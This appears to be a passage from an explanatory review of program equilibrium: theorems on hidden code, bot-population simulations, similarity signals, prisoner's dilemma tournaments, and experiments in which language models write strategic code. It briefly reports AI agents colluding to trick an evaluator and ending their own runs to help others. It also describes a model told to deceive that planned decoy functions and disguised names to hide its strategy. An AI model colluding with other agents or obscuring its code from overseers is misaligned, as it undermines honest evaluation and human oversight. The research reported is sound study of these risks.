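Their theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the equilibria in which each designer picks one program, without randomizing, are exactly the base game's equilibria in unrandomized moves. For the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that some equilibrium has Row's program cooperating.
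2. Row could submit a substitute that looks the same to Column's program but defects on the belief it receives.
3. Column's program receives the same input as before, so it makes the same move.
4. Row gains a point by switching, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Row's program must therefore defect, and so must Column's, by the same argument.
5. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is with full access to code, because DefectBot ignores its input.

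In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every such equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. Steps 1 to 4 show that this player defects. The other would get 0 by cooperating and can always get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so they defect too.

The simplest case the theorem covers is hidden code, where every program looks the same from outside. Letting a designer swap programs after the inspection is equivalent to hiding the code. Duclaux and colleagues also mention black-box testing, where one side sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The program can behave well on all of them and defect on any other input, so tests deter defection only if the program cannot tell a test from the real game.

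The content of the information matters more than the amount. Even many facts about an opponent are useless if a program that defects could produce them all. In the discussion of *reformalizing pd*, one commenter imagined a trusted checker that reports only whether the opponent's code begins with the agreed block. That one bit of information would be enough to support cooperation, because no program that begins with the block can defect against another that does.

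The theorem gives a condition under which the original dilemma returns, but failing to meet it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also don't prove that more transparency always helps. Transparency can expose a defection that would have gone unnoticed, but it also changes the inputs that all the programs receive, which may change their moves.

### Eight programs in a simulated population

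To see what happens in between, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Defecting still gains one point in either case, but the other side's cooperation is now worth three points instead of the base game's two, so there is more to gain from cooperating. The library has eight programs. CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot are familiar, and the other four simulate their opponent against a constant program:

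- TitForTatBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent.

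With full transparency, the equilibria form three separate groups. In one group, both sides always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, both always defect and get 0 each. The third is a single equilibrium in which each designer picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both programs then cooperate in 11 of 18 games, and each designer averages 1.5.

DupocBot has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. It protects the more trusting programs from DefectBot. If two thirds of the opponents are CooperateBots and one third are DupocBots, DefectBot averages 2, the same as every other program. With any more CooperateBots, DefectBot would do better than the others. With the base payoffs, it would match their average when only half of the opponents were CooperateBots.

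The researchers then simulated populations in which a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 populations, and DupocBot was the only survivor in eight populations.

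Under partial transparency, an agent's beliefs about its opponent's program come from one of two kinds of signal. *Behavioral* signals make it hard to tell apart programs that act alike against most opponents. *Syntactic* signals do the same for programs with similarly structured code. The level of transparency is the share, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

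The table gives the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these levels is abrupt. With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioral signals, where they keep cycling and both sides cooperate in about a fifth of games.

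More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. A program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain that the other program is not DefectBot, and these signals can't rule out DefectBot without full transparency. Less cautious programs can cooperate at lower transparency with syntactic signals than with behavioral ones, but the reverse is true for more cautious programs.

The people overseeing AI systems may not want those systems to cooperate with each other. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something to control, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

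### How much depends on the library

The results at full transparency change little with the choice of programs. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs and found the same three levels of cooperation each time. Every population again reached full cooperation with seven and with twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The ten-program library includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, even with DefectBot, so it raises the defectors' payoffs and lowers those of DupocBot, which keeps defectors in check.

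Two match-ups in the main library, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on the open question about proof length. The main results assume that DupocBot finds no short enough proof and defects. If it does find one, both match-ups end in mutual cooperation, the number of groups rises from three to five, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends.

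If DupocBot finds those proofs, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But Duclaux and colleagues don't claim a single sharp threshold, because at the higher levels of caution full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where it is impossible.

A designer in these experiments can also deviate only to one of seven other programs, and none of them defects while giving off the same signal as DupocBot. A designer who is free to write new code might write one that does. If designers could always do this, the theorem would apply and cooperation would disappear, however high the measured level of transparency had been for the original eight programs. The figure of 0.48 therefore applies only to this library and these payoffs, and is not the amount of information that two real AI systems would need.

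### One number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues had already studied programs that have even less information about each other. Each program receives only a single number, which measures how differently the two programs make this decision. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might notice that they come from the same code base.

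In the simplest example, each designer submits only a threshold. Each program receives the distance between the two thresholds plus its own random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if the total is no higher than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers theirs to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. Their program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, because the distance has grown and the threshold has shrunk. The other program cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. By the formula for the base game, the designer who moved gets

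1 + 2(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2,

exactly as before. A larger reduction, or any increase, leaves them with less than 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but only just, since a designer loses nothing by a small move toward defection. If the other side's cooperation were worth more than two points, every such move would be a loss.

The shape of the noise also matters. With the base payoffs and single-peaked noise, the two thresholds must be equal and no higher than the peak. If the noise follows a bell curve, half of it lies above the peak, so each program cooperates at most half the time and each designer gets at most 1.5. If the number is the same whatever the designers submit, the equilibria are those of the base game, as in the model of Duclaux and colleagues.

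Showing programs only how similar they are, instead of each other's full code, has the advantage that it can favor equal bargains. Programs that read each other's code can sustain very unequal ones, as can programs that rely on an artificial measure of similarity. But in games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff if the measure treats the two players alike, rates nothing as more similar to a program than its own copy, and reveals little about programs that are far apart. This is because a designer who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program.

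Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They used a more complex version of the game in which full cooperation is worth −1 to each side and mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but quickly became less cooperative once they began adjusting to each other. They settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. A cooperative equilibrium can therefore be hard for networks to find or keep even when one exists.

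### Translucent players

People cannot read each other's code, but they do give themselves away. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, consider someone who intends to cooperate and is tempted to defect. This player thinks that the other would notice the change of plan with probability *d* and defect in response. Otherwise, the player expects the other to cooperate with probability *q*. In the base game, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − *d*)*q*, so cooperating is better when

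*dq* > 1/2.

A player who is 80% sure of being noticed and 70% sure that the other will cooperate should cooperate, since *dq* is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above the threshold. When *q* is 1, the same condition determines whether an honest designer does better than one who swaps the code. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues used, the threshold for *dq* would be only 1/3.

The players' utilities stay the same, so the game can still be a true prisoner's dilemma. Their belief about what would happen if they defected has changed, and this belief may be false. Capraro and Halpern think that people get used to feeling watched in everyday life and keep this habit when they play anonymously over computers, where there is nothing to notice. Someone with that habit will cooperate with a stranger who cannot see them, and may get 0 if the stranger defects. By contrast, a designer who wants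 the cooperative equilibria of the two earlier models needs signals that actually respond to a change of program.

Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's move, but only 63% did when they didn't know it. Their model predicts a difference in this direction, because a move that is already known can no longer change in response to one's own. By the same reasoning, nobody should cooperate with a player who has already cooperated. But nearly half of the students in the Zürich experiment chose to, which cannot be explained by the belief that the other player might notice one's choice.

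## Code written by people and language models for the game

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong for programs that play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with a prize of half a bitcoin. Each program played every other program once, received its source code and had ten seconds to output C or D. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so no entrant could gain by submitting a program that failed to answer.

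The rules prevented entrants from using the simplest program equilibrium, in which each program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Entrants could describe their programs to each other but could not copy each other's code, and each could enter only one program. Without the one-program limit, the prize might have gone to whoever entered the most CliqueBots. To cooperate safely, a program had to determine whether its opponent would cooperate by reading code that its own designer had never seen.

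### Random moves and luck

Mennen reported in *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results* that the top three of the 21 programs ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, written by Margaret Sy, defected more often than it cooperated. One reader put its defection rate at 80%. Another reader reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entrant | How the program played | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
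|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, mostly D | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random, half C and half D | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, half C and half D | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Apparently always D | 34 | 36.15 |
| Sean Nolan | Always C | 28 | 26.06 |
| oaz | Always C | 26 | 26.10 |
| CooperateBot | Always C | 24 | 26.12 |

The last three programs behaved identically, so the four-point spread in their scores was due to luck. In the reruns, the random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place. An entrant called Quinn came first with 37.08, just ahead of the program that seems to have been a more complicated DefectBot. Against these opponents, a program that always defected could do almost as well as any other.

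Randomness also defeats a program that simulates its opponent once, because the simulated move is a poor guide to the real one. Several entrants said they would have defected against random programs if they had expected so many. One program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own. Another cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy; its author noticed this but didn't bother to fix it. One reader thought the serious entrants had prepared for each other, when most of the field had submitted very simple programs.

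Oesterheld told Filan that he remembered an early tournament, from about 2014, in which programs looked for particular words and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. That doesn't match the results of Mennen's tournament, which simple text tricks did not decide, so Oesterheld may have been thinking of another contest.

Each pair of programs played only once, but the entrants were probably not in a true prisoner's dilemma. The prize went to the highest score, so points for an opponent hurt an entrant's chances of winning. In a contest between two programs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both have been ties. With 21 programs, two that cooperated with each other gained on the other 19, so entrants still had some reason to cooperate. Some entrants also wanted something other than points. One submitted a program that always cooperated to test a guess about the other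 entries, and said that learning how strategies performed was far more interesting than winning.

### A tournament with bets

Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions. Entrants could submit up to three JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters each. Many programs searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. A program can contain that text and still defect, so it can have the green-beard label without the behavior. Filan agreed that the strategy doesn't quite make sense, but thought it was better than nothing for people who couldn't fit real analysis into so little code.

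Traders could bet on which program would win. Filan realized afterwards that he should have submitted one serious program and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else, then bet on the serious one. He would have lost nothing from the helpers' low scores, so the game's payoffs poorly reflected what a bettor wanted. The games were probably also repeated, since at least one entry seems to have used a record of earlier moves.

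### Language models as designers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could do better. To check first that models can read strategic code, they gave twelve models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string.

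These were 2025 models, and newer ones can probably read code better. But a designer who wants to cooperate safely has the harder task of predicting what the opponent will do against the designer's own program, which may itself be reading the opponent's code.

In the main experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other:

1. Each copy saw the results so far and the opponent's program from the previous round.
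2. It described a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a Python program.
3. The two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each could read the other's current code while it ran.
4. The copies then revised their programs, for ten rounds of programming in all.

The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points.

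Each copy had one of three instructions. The first was to maximize its score. The second was to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The third was to mislead the opponent wherever that would help.

In both games, all three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each revision. The cooperative type mostly added defenses against the opponent's previous program. The deceptive type made the most attempts at exploitation and was the only one to use feints with any frequency. From the second round on, more than 90% of the revisions responded to the opponent's previous program.

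Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used the text of its opponent's code. The programs used it most in the first round of programming and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and turned into variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the opponent's previous move. The copies of Kimi-K2 still read the opponent's last program, but only between matches.

Each match had ten moves, and the copies played ten matches in a row, revising their programs between matches. A program could punish defection within a match, and the copy that wrote it could respond in the next one. This repetition limits what we can learn from the experiment about the one-shot game, where tit-for-tat has no previous move to imitate and would cooperate.

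Readers of such code may have to deal with deliberate deception. One plan for the Coin Game described a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It would hide this behind harmless-looking function names and include a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. The finished program left out the decoy, and its prediction step is fairly easy to find, though a more careful author might have hidden it better.

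In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. It wrote the programs in each pair independently, and they could use only text searches and other simple checks. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, 85.5% of the moves were cooperative. After both programs had cooperated in a round, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These programs were much less fragile than CliqueBot. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat when in doubt, which could produce most of the same moves without any check for similarity.

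The researchers also simulated populations of the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In the Coin Game, the type that simply maximized its score took over.

None of this shows that the models were in a true prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative instruction gives the model a goal of not harming its opponent, which the scores leave out. The instruction to maximize the score comes closer to creating a true dilemma, but it only specifies what the points are worth, and the model's training may also have given it a tendency to be fair or helpful.

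### A model that replies to code

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), only the language model reads the players' code. The model, o4-mini, reads one player's program and writes the other player's program in response. The system runs the two programs together and returns any errors and scores to the model as text, and the model revises its program. The model then writes a new program for the first player in the same way. At the end, the system keeps the pair with the highest total score.

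The model was tested on three one-shot coordination games and a foraging task. In each coordination game, both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The model found the best pair of actions almost immediately in all three games. Its results were unstable in the foraging task, where two agents must be next to a piece of food and pick it up together.

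These tests show that a model can write code that coordinates, but not whether it would cooperate if defecting gave it a higher payoff, because no player in them could gain by exploiting the other. Lin and colleagues discuss the prisoner's dilemma only in theory, through FairBot. Their method would probably not lead to stable cooperation in that game, because the finished programs don't read their opponents' code. The best reply to any of them in the one-shot game is therefore to defect. The system might still keep an earlier cooperative pair because of its higher total payoff, but either player could gain by switching to a program that defects.

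### Strategies in plain English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a game in which each strategy is a short document in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, can split an endowment of 60 equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each pair plays twice, so that each player is the dictator once.

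A dictator game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the recipient has no move. But each pair plays in both roles, and the two decisions together do form one. Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), which gives these totals for the row player:

| | Column shares | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Row takes** | 7.54 | 4.11 |

A player gets about 0.68 more by taking than by sharing, whatever the other player does, but both do better if they both share than if they both take. Sharing gives the other player about five times what the sharer loses, compared with twice in the base game.

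The highest-scoring of the nine strategies shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. The strategy that always takes came last, because only the one that always shares would share with it. When the winning strategy was paired with a copy of itself, sharing and taking were both consistent with the text, and Claude chose sharing. Programs needed Löb's theorem or a random stopping rule to settle the same question. Glass also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same documents, since another model might read them differently.

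The result depends partly on the choice of strategies, seven of which were conditional. The players also couldn't display one document and follow another, because the same model applied both players' documents. The documents had no preferences, so Glass assigned the utilities. The game is a good test of whether conditional cooperation still works without formal proofs, but it doesn't test whether two rivals would agree to let a model decide for them.

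### Delegating decisions to programs

The charities in Oesterheld's example, which publish the code that decides their donations, would be playing the program game almost literally. Oesterheld expects the program game to matter more as a model as people delegate more decisions to AI. An auction that publishes its rule for choosing a winner is already transparent on one side, though the bidders keep their strategies private.

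People might also show each other only part of a system, such as a language model's prompt but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Oesterheld suggested experiments of this kind. *Similarity signals* are another form of partial information, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that these signals can lead language models to cooperate.

Agents in a deployed system also face a dilemma only if they have separate interests. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. If those agents didn't mind losing their own runs, they had no dilemma with each other, and the harm fell on the people who needed an honest evaluation.

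Human institutions can also read each other's rules, as when one company reads another's bylaws. Oesterheld described a policy such as "we don't negotiate with terrorists" as something like a line in a country's source code. Critch and colleagues describe how two institutions with DupocBot's rule might start cooperating. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and staff. Both then sign a "cooperative affidavit", which states that the two institutions will cooperate and has the inspection records attached. Each institution reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates under its own rules.

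The affidavit is not a contract, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Its reasoning sounds circular, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that some such arguments are valid for agents that reason formally. Critch and colleagues compare them to self-fulfilling prophecies in economics, such as a currency crisis that happens because people expect it. Whether the argument works for an institution depends on how reliably its staff follow the rules. Staff can interpret a bylaw in several ways, and a board may be able to change it after the inspection.

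Critch and colleagues also argue that players often need to understand each other fairly well to reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game, and that they could use that understanding to show each other commitments and do better. The argument is more persuasive for games in which the best move depends on what the other player will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant, so two players who know nothing about each other can reach mutual defection.

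### Reading a model's weights

An AI system would be hard to read even if its weights were published. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network may have billions of weights, and that reordering its internal units changes the list of weights but not what the network does. If one network had to take in all of another's weights, it would need to be larger than the other, which would then have to grow to read it in return.

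An opponent with the weights could still run the model, so simulation might work even if reading the weights doesn't. But that could take a lot of computation, and a company may not want to give away its most valuable product to make one deal. In the language-model experiments, the model instead writes a short program that makes the move. People can inspect and test the program more easily than the model. The model may still want to exploit a cooperator, so the other side needs assurance that the program will control the move.

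### Agreeing on one equilibrium

Even when each side can read the other's program, there are many possible agreements. Oesterheld said that game theorists often regard folk theorems as good news, but he has mixed feelings because the possible equilibria include many in which a player gets very little. In the base game, the two expected payoffs add up to 2 + *p* + *q*, which is at most 4. If one program requires at least 2.2 and the other at least 2, no plan meets both requirements. If each program defects when it doesn't get its minimum, both designers get 1.

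Filan added that more equilibria make it less likely that two designers will choose the same one. Oesterheld replied that when programs share a source of randomness, the possible payoffs form a continuous region, which may be easier to agree on than a few separate points. Giving the programs less information about each other can also remove some bad equilibria, as in his work on similarity.

The designers must also decide how strictly to enforce a plan. If one side cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, it gains 0.05 points and the other side loses 0.1. Both sides lose far more if the other side's program responds by always defecting, but if it ignores the difference, the first side has a reason to cooperate a little less the next time it writes a program. Oesterheld doesn't think there is a clear general answer.

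The DeepSeek programs suggest that independently written code can sometimes cooperate without exact agreement, but one model wrote both programs from similar instructions. Cooperation may be harder for two companies that use different models and want different shares.

### When one side is more capable

A more capable agent may be able to predict a weaker one that cannot predict it in return. Suppose the weaker agent thinks its opponent will return cooperation with probability *p* and will otherwise defect. It then expects 2*p* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates when *p* is above 1/2. If the stronger agent can predict this, it can defect whenever the weaker one is going to cooperate, and get 3 instead of 2. If the weaker agent is going to defect, the stronger one defects too and gets 1.

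The weaker agent can protect itself by requiring a proof that its opponent will cooperate, as DupocBot does, because a cleverer opponent cannot make a sound proof system prove something false. The stronger agent then has to make its code understandable to the weaker one, but the weaker agent still has to see the code that will actually run.

The weaker agent also has to know which action counts as cooperation. Actions in the world often aren't labeled the way moves in the base game are. People might be able to prove that a superhuman AI would give them a particular design for a new machine, and know exactly what the design was, but still be unable to tell whether building the machine would help or harm them.

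A stronger agent might also try to get a larger share. It could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time, and only if the other program always cooperates. Under those terms, the stronger agent gets 2.4 points and the weaker agent gets 1.2. If the weaker agent sees this program before choosing its own, its best reply is to accept, since refusing would leave it with at most 1 point.

But the weaker agent could do the same thing by committing first to a simple program that accepts nothing less than equal cooperation. The stronger agent would then do best to accept that. Intelligence helps an agent foresee such a commitment, but foreseeing it doesn't help if it is already irrevocable. The advantage goes to whichever agent can commit first and get the other to believe it. A more capable agent may often be better at this, but the payoffs don't guarantee it. An agent in the base game can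 always get at least 1 by defecting, however capable its opponent is.

That protection disappears if the weaker side has no move that affects the stronger one. Glass imagines an advanced species meeting a much less advanced one in space and deciding alone whether to share or take everything. The advanced species might share because it could later meet an even more powerful species that would judge it by how it had treated others. It has no such reason in a single game that nobody else will examine.
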